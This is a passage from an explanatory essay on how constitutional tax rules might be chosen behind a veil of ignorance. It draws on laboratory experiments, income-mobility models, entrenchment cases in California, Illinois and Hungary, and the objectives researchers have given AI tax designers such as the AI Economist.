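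This comparison probably overstates how much the veil helps people stand by a redistributive rule. All of the informed people in it had been in a poor field when they chose to help poor fields. Some were presumably following their own interests, and they did the same when their field changed. People behind the veil couldn't have chosen for that reason. The extra round was also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping a principle. In the study with openly artificial players and in the fifth study, Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people kept their choice.

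They attribute the veil's effect mainly to thoughts about fairness. In the initial study, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations of their choices accounted for about 51% of the variation in what they chose behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk. But participants wrote these explanations after choosing, and someone who wanted insurance might well describe the choice as fair. Hörisch's method is more convincing because it removes the other person and measures what changes. The result with openly artificial players also suggests that concern for others can't be the whole explanation, since there was hardly anyone to be fair to.

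The wording mattered too. In the fifth study, participants saw charts of who would get what, but the principles were called only "Principle A" and "Principle B". The veil then had no significant effect. Weidinger and colleagues take this to mean that people need a description in words to reason morally about a principle. It could also mean that people feel a sympathy when they read "most disadvantaged" that they don't feel when they see the same numbers. A government that asked citizens to choose an objective for an AI tax designer would have to worry about this, because the program would act on the numbers rather than the wording.

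Participants couldn't choose a guaranteed minimum, the clear favourite of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups, so the majority for helping the worst-off doesn't contradict those earlier experiments. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing a mixed rule like the guaranteed minimum. The result is early and comes from one game, played by people living in Britain for a maximum harvesting bonus of £1.50. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers call it "only a part of the puzzle" and hope it will be repeated with other uses of AI and in other regions and cultures.

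### From the laboratory to a constitution

The size of the stakes matters most for what we can learn about insurance. Two thirds of the students in Hörisch's experiment transferred something when they faced the gamble alone. If they had weighed the €16 against everything they would earn in their lives, they should have been almost indifferent to the risk and transferred nothing. Their average transfer is about what someone with $\eta = 0.4$ would choose if this were the only money they would ever have. That value is well below those in the British guidance, but it would be a mistake to use it for income tax, because a person who accepts a gamble over a few euros may be very cautious about thirty years of poverty.

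The participants weren't typical citizens either. Almost three quarters of Durante and colleagues' students called themselves liberal, and nearly two thirds of Hörisch's were studying economics or business. We therefore can't derive a tax rate for a real country from the averages. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable, since the same kinds of people took part in each, but they can still depend on who was recruited. If Hörisch had recruited only men, she would have concluded that the veil only creates risk.

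The veil in laboratory experiments is also much closer to Harsanyi's than to Rawls's. Participants usually know all the possible incomes and their chances of getting each one, and at worst they earn very little from the experiment. Rawls recommended maximin for different conditions, so a student who rejects it in the laboratory isn't disagreeing with him. These experiments are better evidence of what self-interested people would do if they had equal chances, the case Niskanen and Zeckhauser analysed.

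Their models also let people work less when taxes rise. Durante and colleagues' students couldn't do this, because their earnings before tax were fixed. The experimenters instead used a loss of revenue to represent the damage that taxes do, and told the students how large it would be. Citizens choosing a real rule would have to estimate that damage themselves, and they might disagree about it as much as about fairness.

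The most useful evidence for assessing Buchanan and Tullock's argument shows how easily partial knowledge of their own positions divides people. Durante and colleagues asked students to predict their ranks before they had seen any quiz questions or played the game. Students who expected to come first or second chose an average tax of 3%, while those who expected one of the bottom three places chose 76%. Their guesses were often wrong, but they divided the students almost as sharply as real knowledge did. Adults choosing a tax rule for next year would know far more about their prospects than these students did, so uncertainty could lead them to agree only if the rule applied well beyond the incomes they can foresee.

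## How long must a rule last before people cannot tell whether they will gain?

If people change income class as slowly as American estimates suggest, a tax rule would have to last several decades, and probably longer than a lifetime, before rich and poor wanted similar rates. If a rule lasts only five or ten years, most people are almost as sure whether they will gain as they are in an ordinary vote.

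The constitutional level and the in-period vote are therefore two ends of a scale of uncertainty, as Niskanen suggested. In 1985 Buchanan and the economist Geoffrey Brennan wrote that people find it harder to foresee their own gain when a rule lasts longer or applies more generally. A dairy farmer will probably oppose a cut in the support price of milk, because he knows what it would cost him. He might accept a permanent rule against political interference in any price, because he buys many things whose prices the government also supports.

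### How quickly do prospects even out?

Suppose half the people in a society earn £20,000 and half earn £60,000, so the average is £40,000. Every year, each person has the same chance $p$ of moving to the other class. A poor person now earns half the average, and their expected income $n$ years from now, as a share of the average, is

$$1 - \tfrac12(1-2p)^n.$$

| Yearly chance of changing class | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
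| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 51% | 59% | 73% |
| 5% | 55% | 83% | 98% |
| 10% | 60% | 95% | almost 100% |

If people have a 5% chance each year of switching between poor and rich, someone who is poor today can predict almost nothing about their income in 30 years. If the chance is 1%, they can still predict a lot, because they are more than three times as likely to be poor then as rich.

The 1% row is probably the most realistic of the three. Bénabou and Ok's *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution* cites estimates of between 0.35 and 0.55 for the correlation between the logarithms of American parents' and children's incomes. In the two-class example, the correlation between a person's class now and in $n$ years is $(1-2p)^n$. If a generation lasts 30 years, the yearly chance of changing class, $p$, must be between 1.0% and 1.7% to match those estimates. The match is only rough,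 because real incomes take more than two values and the estimates compare parents with children instead of following one person.

A rule that lasts 30 years also covers next year, when people have a very good idea of what they will earn. What matters to a voter is the whole period. The next table uses the formula for an advance chooser from earlier, with an elasticity of 0.25 and $\eta = 1$. It assumes that people give every year equal weight and can't save in good years for bad ones. Each cell gives the tax rate that a poor person wants, followed by the rate that a rich person wants:

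| Yearly chance of changing class | Rule lasts 1 year | Rule lasts 10 years | Rule lasts 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 66%, 0% | 65%, 0% | 62%, 0% |
| 5% | 65%, 0% | 59%, 0% | 50%, 20% |
| 10% | 63%, 0% | 52%, 14% | 44%, 31% |

Someone with an equal chance of being in either class every year would choose a tax rate of 38%. In the bottom row, both classes prefer rates fairly close to that when the rule lasts 30 years. In the top row, a rule that long hardly changes the rates they prefer. The rich want no tax unless the rule lasts at least 78 years in the top row, 14 in the middle row and 6 in the bottom row.

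### Voters who expect to rise

In this example a poor person's expected income approaches the average but never passes it, so one who didn't mind risk would always gain from some redistribution. Bénabou and Ok asked whether people now below the average could realistically expect to rise above it. If so, they might vote against a lasting tax even if taxes did no economic damage.

This sounds impossible for more than a few people, but Bénabou and Ok construct an example in which it is true of 44% of families. There are three incomes, and a child's chances depend on the parent's income:

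| Parent's income | Share of families | Child's chance of $16,000 | Child's chance of $36,000 | Child's chance of $91,000 | Child's expected income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $16,000 | 33% | 50% | 50% | 0% | $26,000 |
| $36,000 | 44% | 38.5% | 30% | 31.5% | $45,600 |
| $91,000 | 23% | 0% | 60% | 40% | $58,000 |

The average income is about $41,900 in every generation. Today 77% of families are below the average, but 67% have children who can expect to be above it. If people care only about expected income, a large majority will vote to equalise incomes now, and two-thirds will vote against equalising them in the next generation.

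The result comes from how a parent's income affects a child's prospects, not from anyone in the example being too optimistic. Raising a parent's income from $16,000 to $36,000 raises the child's expected income by $19,600, while going from $36,000 to $91,000 adds only another $12,400. Economists call this relationship concave because each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Poor families' children have such low expected incomes that they pull the average below what a middle family expects for its child. As before, 23% of the next generation will be rich.

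Bénabou and Ok prove that some concavity is necessary for this kind of result. When people can predict their incomes exactly, concavity also ensures that more people vote against a tax the longer it will last. When incomes depend partly on luck, that result needs a further assumption about how concavity builds up over time. Voters must also expect the policy to last and not care much more about the present than the future.

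Duration has a different effect here from the one Buchanan and Tullock described. The poorest third know that they would lose from a permanent ban on redistribution, and the richest know that they would gain. The middle families have changed sides and now favor the ban. A constitutional ban could therefore win two thirds of the vote without a veil of uncertainty.

The all-or-nothing choice in this model exaggerates how far people must expect to rise before they change their votes. Dorsch (2010) points out in *Social Mobility and the Demand for Public Consumption Expenditures* that mobility affects the outcome only if the median voter expects to pass the average, because voters want either complete equality or no tax. In Dorsch's own model, taxes pay for public goods such as parks and roads, and the median voter wants less of them if they expect their income to rise at all. A linear tax that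 discourages work has a similar effect. The poor people in the two-class example want a slightly lower rate when the rule lasts longer, although they never expect to pass the average.

### Why fear of falling matters more

The middle families' children are more likely to become poor than rich. With square-root utility ($\eta = 0.5$), a middle family values its children's prospects the same as a certain income of about $40,300. That is less than the average income, so the family would prefer equal shares. Bénabou and Ok calculate that it would reject complete equality only if $\eta$ were below 0.35. In another version they give, the middle has a better chance of rising and the limit is 1, the lowest value in the British guidance. In the first version, if the family could choose any linear tax rather than only accept or reject complete equality, it would want at least a small tax once $\eta$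 passed about 0.17.

Bénabou and Ok then looked for the effect in American data on how families moved between tenths of the income distribution. They calculated what share of the population would gain from equalising incomes at various points in the future. These are their results using annual incomes and mobility between 1979 and 1986:

| Year in which incomes are equalised | No risk aversion | $\eta = 0.25$ | $\eta = 0.5$ |
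| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| In 7 years | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| In 14 years | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| In 21 years | 48% | 64% | 73% |

People who don't mind risk support redistribution less the further ahead they look, and once they look about 20 years ahead, a narrow majority opposes it. But even a modest dislike of risk reverses the trend. Bénabou and Ok conclude that the hope of moving up the income scale probably has little effect on elections unless voters have very low risk aversion.

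The narrow majority is uncertain. Using five-year average incomes, which smooth out temporary changes and data errors, Bénabou and Ok found that 51% of people would still gain from equalisation 21 years ahead. Each row also concerns a single future year. Support would fall by less for a tax that began now and lasted 21 years, because it would include the early years, when most people know they would gain. To look beyond seven years, Bénabou and Ok had to assume that the same pattern of movement repeated, and all their data are from the United States before 1987.

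The results in the last column are more favorable to a lasting redistributive rule. As moderately risk-averse people look further ahead, more of them want redistribution, because some who are now above the average might fall below it. With annual incomes and the 1969–1976 data, support at $\eta = 0.5$ reaches 81% when people look 21 years ahead. A rule with that much support would still fail if the constitution required everyone to agree.

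### Not knowing what other people could earn

Voters can know their own incomes but not how a tax will work, because they don't know what other people could earn. Laslier, Trannoy and Van Der Straeten (2003), in *Voting under ignorance of job skills of unemployed*, study a society that votes in every period on a linear tax with an equal grant. Voters can work out workers' skills from their earnings, but can only guess at the skills of people who don't work. After each vote, they see who takes a job and revise their guesses.

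Suppose people will work only for more than £9 an hour after tax. Someone who can produce £15 an hour will work only if the tax is below 40%. At a tax of 50%, everyone who can produce £18 or less stays at home, and voters can't tell whether these people could produce £17 or £5. If voters believe it is £5, they will expect a lower tax to bring in no new taxpayers. They keep the tax at 50%, so they never see evidence that they are wrong.

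Laslier and colleagues prove that the tax eventually settles at or above the rate that fully informed voters would choose. It doesn't settle below that rate because skilled people reveal their skills by working, which keeps voters from permanently overestimating how many highly skilled people there are. Voters may still overestimate how many people have very low skills. A temporary tax cut could correct this mistake, but voters in the model consider only the current period, so they never try a cut just to learn from it.

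This kind of ignorance doesn't encourage people to be impartial, because a well-paid worker still knows that they pay more than they receive. It also may not fade with repeated votes, and a long-lasting rule with a high tax could preserve it for as long as the rule lasts. People choosing a tax for several decades might therefore agree more about whom they want to protect without knowing any more about what the protection will cost.

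### Did real constitution-makers know their interests?

The people who write constitutions know their wealth, class and region. Some delegates at the 1787 US Constitutional Convention argued that this knowledge shouldn't matter much. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) quotes George Mason, who told the convention that within a few years the descendants of the wealthy would certainly be spread among the lowest classes. Gouverneur Morris asked how anyone could know which state he or his children would live in the following year.

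These appeals mostly failed. According to Vermeule, delegates from large and small states often pursued their short-term interests and settled many of the major questions by open bargaining. He cites a 1988 study by Robert McGuire, who found that votes at the convention were correlated with the economic interests of the delegates' constituents and, less strongly, with those of the delegates themselves. We can't generalize from one convention to all constitution-makers, and delegates who defended their constituents may have thought this was their job. Even so, the convention is evidence against assuming that people are impartial when they write a lasting rule.

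Mason's prediction was also too confident. With a 1% yearly chance of changing class, a rich family has a 23% chance of being poor after 30 years and a 43% chance after a century. A delegate would have to care about his great-grandchildren almost as much as about himself for these chances to affect his vote much.

Vermeule attributes the failure to people discounting the future. If they care much more about the next few years than about later ones, they can sensibly choose the rule that suits them now, however long it will last. In the two-class example, if the yearly chance of changing class is 1% and people discount the future at 3% a year, the rich want no tax even if the rule will last for ever, because the years in which they expect to be rich count for much more than the years in which they might be poor.

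### Making the future count

One remedy is to delay when a rule takes effect. People know most about their interests over the next few years, and a delay removes those years from the decision. Vermeule's example is the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, under which a change in congressional pay can't take effect until after the next House election. A member who might lose that election can't be sure whether a pay rise will go to them or to a rival.

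A similar delay could help with taxes, but it would have to be much longer, because people change income class more slowly than politicians lose their seats. In the example with 3% discounting and a permanent rule, the rich want a small tax only if it starts at least nine years from now. Without discounting, delaying a 30-year rule by 30 years lowers the rate the poor want from 62% to 54% and raises the rate the rich want from 0% to 10%. The two classes still want very different rates, and people who are poor today would wait 30 years for any help.

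Delay can also discourage people from acting at all. Vermeule argues that self-interest is part of what motivates officials, so rules that hide who will benefit may leave them too little reason to act. He thinks this may explain why the US Constitution applies such rules mainly to Congress, which the framers feared would do too much, and rarely to the president.

General wording creates uncertainty in a different way. Vermeule imagines a law that would execute anyone named Vermeule who steals in the future. Legislators could pass it at no risk to themselves, whereas a law against all future theft might apply to their friends. But a general law can still have predictable victims. If it punishes everyone who has already committed some act, legislators know whether it applies to them. A one-off tax on all fortunes above £10 million on a past date would have the same weakness, because every voter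 would know whether they had to pay.

An income tax on future earnings avoids that problem, but a surgeon of 40 can still predict quite accurately who will pay a uniform rate of 50%. General wording creates more doubt when it leaves the rate open. If a constitution only requires one schedule for everyone, the surgeon can't be sure how much later majorities will take, and may support the rule as protection against being singled out. The poor may support it too, since it would stop a coalition of the middle and the rich from excluding them from the grant. The surgeon and the poor could agree on the rule because it leaves the amount of redistribution to later votes.

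## Will later majorities keep a redistributive rule chosen in advance?

A later majority will keep a redistributive rule if enough voters still gain from it, and otherwise only if the rule is hard to change. If people promise to share their income before they know what it will be, those who turn out to be rich have a reason to break the promise. Brennan and Buchanan (1980), in *The Power to Tax*, admit that their case for constitutional limits on taxes rests on the "belief, or faith, that constitutions can work". They think such rules have restrained governments in the past, but they don't try to explain why.

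Poorer voters, as well as richer ones, can overturn a rule chosen in advance. The five people in the earlier example would earn £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £50,000 and £90,000 without a tax. With $\eta = 1$, they would choose a tax rate of 47% in advance. Once they know their incomes, the two richest want a lower rate, but the other three outvote them and raise it to 50%. If the incomes were instead £10,000, £20,000, £40,000, £50,000 and £80,000, they would choose 44% in advance, and the median voter would have exactly the average income. That voter gains nothing from the tax, so three of the five vote to abolish it.

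Suppose a change needs a two-thirds majority, or four of these five people. This requirement keeps the tax in place in the society where the median voter has the average income, but in the other society it only protects the rich from a slightly higher rate. Entrenchment (making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law) therefore helps a redistributive rule mainly where the deciding voter has at least the average income.

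### Giving the middle a reason to pay

People choosing a rule in advance can also design it so that later voters will want to keep it. Casamatta, Cremer and Pestieau (1997), in *On the political sustainability of redistributive social insurance systems*, study a society that chooses the type of social insurance behind a veil of ignorance and later votes on the tax that pays for it. Everyone has an even chance of losing all their income, for example through illness. A person who normally earns $w$, in a society where the average is $\bar{w}$, then receives

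$$t\left[(1-\alpha)\bar{w} + \alpha w\right].$$

Here $t$ is the tax rate, and $\alpha$ measures how closely benefits follow contributions. At $\alpha = 0$ everyone gets the same benefit. At $\alpha = 1$ people get back what they paid in, on average, and nothing goes from rich to poor.

If the constitution could fix the tax rate as well, the flat benefit would be best under both the difference principle and the expected-utility rule. A later vote on the tax rate can change that. In one of the paper's examples, three equally large groups earn £5,000, £14,000 and £15,000 (reading the paper's units as thousands of pounds). A private insurer pays out 90p for every pound of premiums. A flat public benefit returns only 81p per pound of tax to someone in the middle group, because that person pays tax on £14,000 but gets a benefit based on the average income of £11,333. The middle and rich groups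 therefore vote for a tax rate of zero, and the poor have to buy private insurance.

Linking 47.5% of the benefit to contributions raises the middle group's return to 90p. Casamatta and colleagues assume that people who are indifferent between the two kinds of insurance vote for the public one, so the middle group now supports it. The rich still want no tax and the middle group wants a high one, which leaves the poor with the deciding vote. The next table works out what a poor person ends up with under four different rules:

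| Rule chosen first | Tax rate chosen later | Poor person's income when earning | Poor person's income when not earning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat benefit, private insurance legal | 0% | £2,420 | £2,320 |
| 47.5% link, private insurance legal | 41.3% | £2,930 | £3,440 |
| Flat benefit, private insurance illegal | 54.4% | £2,280 | £6,170 |
| 26.1% link, private insurance illegal | 53.2% | £2,340 | £5,150 |

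Under the utility function in this example, the second row is best for the poor. They would still do better with a flat benefit and a fixed tax of about 36%, which would give them £3,220 when earning and £4,040 when not. If a constitution promised the flat benefit but let later voters set the tax, the poor would have no public insurance.

The bottom two rows show a different problem. Without private insurance, people in the middle group want a large public benefit because they have more income to replace, so they vote for a higher tax than the poor can comfortably pay. Linking benefits to contributions helps the poor here by lowering the tax a little. But if private insurers returned 95p per pound, keeping the middle group's support would require a link of about 74%, and the poor would do better under a ban on private insurance.

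Under the difference principle, the first choice departs from the flat benefit only when the middle group earns more than the average, so with incomes of 5, 6 and 15, the flat benefit is best. A utilitarian would link just 2.1% of the benefit to contributions if private insurance were illegal, and none of it otherwise. The problem can arise even though the median income is below the average in most countries. Casamatta and colleagues point out that low turnout among the poor can make the deciding voter richer than average. Someone below the average may also oppose redistribution if they are much less likely than poorer people to lose their income.

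### Paying the middle to defend a plan

Scheuer and Wolitzky (2016), in *Capital Taxation under Political Constraints*, consider the opposite threat, that later voters will want more redistribution than the plan allows. People work and save in the first period and live on their savings in the second. The government announces its taxes at the start, but in the second period voters can replace the plan with a reform that takes from people above the average and gives to those below it. Voters are tempted to do this because the savings already exist, so taking them no longer discourages the work that produced them.

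Suppose that five people would have £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £50,000 and £90,000 in the second period. Sharing everything equally would give them £40,000 each, and the three poorest would vote for it. The government can prevent this by planning to move £10,000 from the richest person to the middle one, which gives the two poorest nothing. The middle person would then have £40,000 either way, and so no reason to vote for equal sharing.

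To keep a later majority from overturning its plan, the government in the model subsidises saving for a middle class and taxes everyone else's savings at the same marginal rate. The marginal tax on savings therefore follows a U shape, high for the poor, low or negative for the middle class, and high again for the rich. If the government could guarantee that its plan would last, it would set this tax at zero for everyone. Scheuer and Wolitzky prove that the U shape appears whatever welfare weights the government uses, even if it puts almost all the weight on the poorest. Such a government can still help the poor through taxes on earnings, but it has to pay the middle class to protect the plan.

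A two-thirds rule would make this payment unnecessary in the five-person example, because the two richest people could block the reform. Entrenchment and concessions to the middle are therefore substitutes. The U shape also depends on people voting only for their own financial gain. When Scheuer and Wolitzky let voters have other reasons to like or dislike a reform, the government may subsidise the savings of the poor too, because a small amount of money matters a lot to them and can change their votes.

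Scheuer and Wolitzky's main historical example is Germany under Otto von Bismarck in the late nineteenth century. Bismarck, a conservative chancellor who feared the socialist movement, introduced state pensions and gave civil servants generous benefits. The sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen describes these policies as a deliberate attempt to secure the loyalty of workers and the middle class. The example fits the model well, but it is a single case, and Scheuer and Wolitzky use it to motivate their assumptions, so it can't also test them.

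### Making redistribution wasteful

The person designing the institutions may not want redistribution to survive. Aysan and Evrenk's *Designing a leaky bucket* (2015) adds waste to the Meltzer–Richard model. Some of the money taxpayers give up never reaches anyone else, because governments spend it on administration or provide things that people value at less than they cost. The paper cites a Jamaican school lunch programme that cost the state $400 for benefits that households valued at about $158.

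In their model, somebody richer than the median voter decides at the constitutional level how wasteful the system will be. Later, the median voter chooses the tax rate. We can add waste to the median-voter formula from earlier by multiplying the grant by the share of revenue that gets through. With the original five incomes and an elasticity of 0.25, the median voter then chooses these rates:

| Share of revenue wasted | Tax rate | Grant per person |
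| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | £16,800 |
| 10% | 40% | £12,700 |
| 20% | 20% | £6,100 |
| 25% | 0% | £0 |

The prospect of wasting a quarter of the revenue is enough to end redistribution, even without a ban. No money is then wasted, because no tax is collected.

Everyone loses the same amount when the grant shrinks, but richer people gain more from the lower tax. If the designer can choose any level of waste up to 25%, someone who would earn more than about £36,300 without a tax prefers the most wasteful system, and someone who would earn less prefers an efficient one. Aysan and Evrenk prove a similar result under strong assumptions about how people respond to taxes. Their designer always chooses either the least or the most waste possible, and switches between them at an income between the median and the average.

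This may help explain why more unequal countries don't redistribute more. Suppose someone at the 60th percentile designs the institutions in every country. Their income could be above the switching point in a very unequal country and below it in a more equal one. The unequal country would then get the wasteful system and might redistribute less. Aysan and Evrenk don't test this, because they lack reliable data on waste across countries. They do cite research by Terry Karl on pacts in which Latin American elites obtained protection against redistribution before accepting democracy. They also cite a worldwide study by Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo, who found that democracy was associated with more redistribution when elites were weak during the transition.

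### What can a constitution fix?

Brennan and Buchanan imagine a government that raises as much money as it can. They think that people choosing a constitution should guard against such a government, though they don't claim that every government behaves this way.

A constitution can limit what the government may tax. If the tax covers only some kinds of income or spending, people can switch to others when the rate gets too high, so the government has less to gain from raising it. Brennan and Buchanan therefore defend some loopholes, which most economists want to close. For someone who wants income insurance, this protection has a serious drawback, because easier avoidance works like a higher elasticity and so lowers the best tax rate.

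A ceiling on the tax rate is simpler. Brennan and Buchanan think it is particularly useful for taxes on property, because people build up wealth over many years and can't easily change course when a tax rises. But a ceiling on one tax encourages the government to raise others. Some American states have instead tried to limit total revenue or spending as a share of income. Brennan and Buchanan note that this is closer to what supporters of small government want, but harder for voters to understand and for courts to enforce.

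Many constitutions require uniform taxes. *Tax Rules* (Gersbach, Hahn and Imhof, 2010) quotes the Texas constitution, which requires taxation to be "equal and uniform", and uses a model to show why people might want such a rule even if the government can still choose who receives subsidies. Suppose 100 people vote on a project that costs £1,000 and is worth £15 each to ten of them and nothing to the rest. If the ten can choose who pays, they can charge 49 other people £20.41 each and win with the remaining 51 votes, including their own. Under a uniform tax, they have to give 41 other people subsidies that cover their tax to win a majority. The tax is then £16.95 each, which is more than the project is worth to the ten, so they drop it.

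In the model of Gersbach and colleagues, limiting subsidies while leaving taxes completely free is worse than having no rules at all. Buchanan and Congleton, in *Politics by Principle, Not Interest*, go further and propose that politics should follow a general principle against special treatment for particular groups. Buchanan kept returning to a flat tax with an equal grant as one way to apply it. This design would keep the poor in the scheme, but a majority could still set the tax rate at zero.

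All these limits restrict how the government takes or gives money, but none requires it to redistribute. A constitution can require that only by imposing a positive duty. Article 53 of the Italian constitution requires a progressive tax system, and section 27 of the South African one gives everyone a right to social security, which the state must realise over time within its available resources. Such duties leave a lot to later majorities. A flat tax with an equal grant has average rates that rise with income whether the rate is 5% or 50%, so a duty of progressivity alone does little to determine how much the government redistributes. A right to social security could protect a minimum income more directly, but somebody still has to decide how high the minimum is and which taxes will pay for it. Such duties are also harder for courts to enforce than limits, because a court can strike down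 a forbidden tax more easily than it can write a budget.

### California, Illinois and Hungary

Californians approved Proposition 13 by about two to one in June 1978, in what Brennan and Buchanan see as a revolt by ordinary taxpayers. The measure limited the tax on real property to 1% of its value and required a two-thirds majority in the state legislature for new taxes. These limits have been hard to loosen. In 2020 voters narrowly rejected Proposition 15, which would have raised taxes on many large commercial properties by assessing them at their current market value.

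The two-thirds rule makes taxes harder to raise, but a simple majority can still cut them. The rule therefore protects people from paying more without similarly protecting those who depend on the revenue. To preserve a particular amount of redistribution, a constitution would have to make cuts as difficult as increases.

Illinois offers a closer test of a uniform-rate clause. Article IX of its 1970 constitution requires any income tax to have "a non-graduated rate". In 2020 the legislature asked voters to remove this requirement, having already passed a schedule that would raise rates only on incomes above $250,000. About 53% voted against the change. If people voted only in their own financial interest, we would expect the opposite result, because very few voters earned that much. Opponents had argued that the legislature would later use its new power to raise taxes on the middle class.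 If voters believed this, they were behaving much as Brennan and Buchanan would expect, by giving up a possible gain to limit future majorities. But both sides spent heavily on the campaign, and voters may have distrusted the state government, so the result is weak evidence for any one explanation.

In Hungary, the governing majority used entrenchment much more widely. The country's new constitution, the Fundamental Law of 2011, left the basic rules on taxes and pensions to "cardinal laws", which need a two-thirds majority in parliament to pass or change. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, objected. A summary of its opinion, *Hungary*, argues that financial and social policies should not be "cemented in a cardinal law", because ordinary majorities usually decide them. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, warned that the ruling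 majority might be trying to lock in its own preferences. It also criticised how hastily the constitution had been adopted, without broad agreement between political parties.

The Fundamental Law also bars the Constitutional Court from reviewing most tax and budget laws while state debt is more than half of GDP, as The Orange Files' *Venice Commission Criticism of the Fundamental Law and the Fourth Amendment* explains. The exceptions include laws that infringe the right to life. So the rules made it harder for a later parliament to change taxes and for taxpayers to challenge them in court.

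Supporters described Hungary's constitution as hard as granite, but the governing parties then used their two-thirds majority to amend it many times. A new government took office in May 2026, promising to restore the rule of law, and by June it had published a draft of the seventeenth amendment. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights organisation, responded that even temporary constitutional changes need broad consultation and shouldn't follow too rigid a timetable. The repeated amendments show that a two-thirds rule does little to restrain a party that controls two thirds of parliament, though it can seriously restrict the next government if that government wins a smaller majority.

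### Should one generation bind the next?

Thomas Jefferson thought that the dead had no right to govern the living. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, he calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and proposed that every constitution and law expire after that period. His objection is stronger for tax rules because they affect who owns what. If changing a tax rule takes a two-thirds vote, people who do well under it need only a third of the votes to keep it.

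One reply is that people can consent to rules even when they dislike particular results. Brennan and Buchanan compare this to a tennis player who agreed to the height of the net before the game but wishes it were lower after hitting a bad shot. They argue that if every majority can redistribute the tax burden, groups will keep trying to shift it onto each other, and over time everyone should expect to lose. That gives people a reason to want stable rules. But someone born after the agreement never consented to it. Brennan and Buchanan also hold that only actual agreement can ultimately show that a rule is desirable, so a rule that most living people reject is hard to justify.

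Their argument is stronger when a majority threatens a minority's basic rights. If ordinary votes could decide everything, they point out, a Democratic majority could legalise the murder of Republicans. Few people would want to reopen that question every 19 years. It's much less clear that a tax rate deserves the same protection. The two richest people in the five-person example are a minority, but so are the two poorest in the society where the other three would abolish the tax. Protecting minorities is a reason for a maximum tax in the first case and a minimum grant in the second.

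An expiry date would let each generation consent for itself. Madison replied to Jefferson that people would fight over property as each deadline approached, and that nobody could rely on its value in the meantime. He also thought that the living owed something for the improvements they had inherited. Another difficulty is that people choosing a shorter redistributive rule know more about whether they will gain from it, and 19 years may be too short to create much uncertainty. In the earlier two-class example, with a 1% yearly chance of changing class, the rich wanted no tax unless the rule would last at least 78 years.

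If the tax ends on its expiry date, opponents can wait and then block its renewal, whereas if it continues until a majority replaces it, supporters can block a replacement. A society could avoid favouring either side by letting the old rule continue for a year or two while voters choose a new one by simple majority, but their choice would then depend on what they had learned about their incomes.

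## What have AI tax designers been told to maximise, and who decided?

Researchers have usually chosen what an AI tax designer maximises, most often a formula that gives a higher score when incomes are both high and equal. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, instead trained a system to win votes from people who already knew whether they were rich or poor. None of the systems described here has an objective that people chose before they knew their own position.

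### How the planner and the workers learn

The AI Economist trains a tax planner and a group of simulated workers together. This is difficult because the best tax depends on how the workers respond, which they are still learning. If the planner set very high taxes before the workers had learned to earn anything, they might stop working and never find out what they could have earned.

Zheng and colleagues therefore begin without taxes and phase in the penalty for effort, so that the workers can learn which activities earn money. They then add taxes at almost random rates, capped at 10% at first, to get the workers used to many different schedules before the planner starts to improve its own. In each simulated year the planner picks a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of five percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. It can see incomes, prices and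 trades, but not how skilled each worker is.

Zheng and colleagues first checked the method in a simpler economy of 100 workers who don't trade, where Saez's formula gives the best tax. The planner arrived at almost the same schedule. In the economy with trade, the planner did better than the formula. With four workers, it raised the weighted average of their utilities by about 8% and equality times productivity by about 12%. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

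Trade explains much of the difference. When the tax on the most skilled builder goes up, that worker buys less wood and stone, so the poorer workers who gather them earn less, even though they don't pay the higher rate. Saez's formula leaves this effect out. The workers also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years so that more of it fell into low-tax brackets.

Whether an AI-designed tax beat Saez's formula among real people depended on the objective. In the first version of the paper, from 2020, Zheng and colleagues reported that an AI-designed tax balanced equality and productivity 16% better than Saez's formula in simulation. In a game with paid online participants, an AI-designed tax balanced the two only about as well as Saez's formula, but it scored higher on the other objective, which gives low earners more weight.

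### What the two objectives count

Zheng and colleagues chose both objectives themselves. In the first one, productivity is the total of everyone's income. Equality comes from the Gini coefficient $G$, rescaled so that it is 0 when one person has everything and 1 when all incomes are the same. For $N$ people with incomes $c_1$ (the poorest) to $c_N$ (the richest), the objective is

$$\left(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,G\right)\sum_{k=1}^{N} c_k \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{2(N-k)}{N-1}\,c_k .$$

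The right-hand side, which follows from the definition of the Gini coefficient, shows the welfare weights. In a society of five, an extra pound counts 2 if it goes to the poorest person, then 1.5, 1, 0.5 and, for the richest, 0. The richest person's earnings matter only because they can pay for transfers to other people. The weights depend on rank alone, so the poorest person counts twice as much as the middle one whether the poorest person's income is a half or a hundredth of the middle person's. The formula also leaves out effort, so the planner would get a higher score if everyone worked to exhaustion for slightly more income.

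The second objective does subtract the disutility of effort. It averages the workers' utilities, weighting each worker in inverse proportion to income. Zheng and colleagues set $\eta$ at 0.23, so an extra coin adds utility in proportion to $1/c^{0.23}$, and multiplying by the weight of $1/c$ gives $1/c^{1.23}$. An unweighted sum of utilities would value the coin the same way if $\eta$ were 1.23, which is within the range in the British guidance.

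This is true only if the weights use income after tax. The paper's main text describes them as using income before tax, while the formula in its technical section uses the coins that workers hold. The distinction matters, as we can see by applying the objectives to the earlier society of five people who would earn £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £50,000 and £90,000 without a tax. With a linear tax, an equal grant and an elasticity of 0.25, the best rates are:

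| Objective | Tax rate |
| --- | --- |
| Utilities weighted by the inverse of income after tax | 50% |
| Equality times productivity | 58% |
| Utilities weighted by the inverse of income before tax | 64% |

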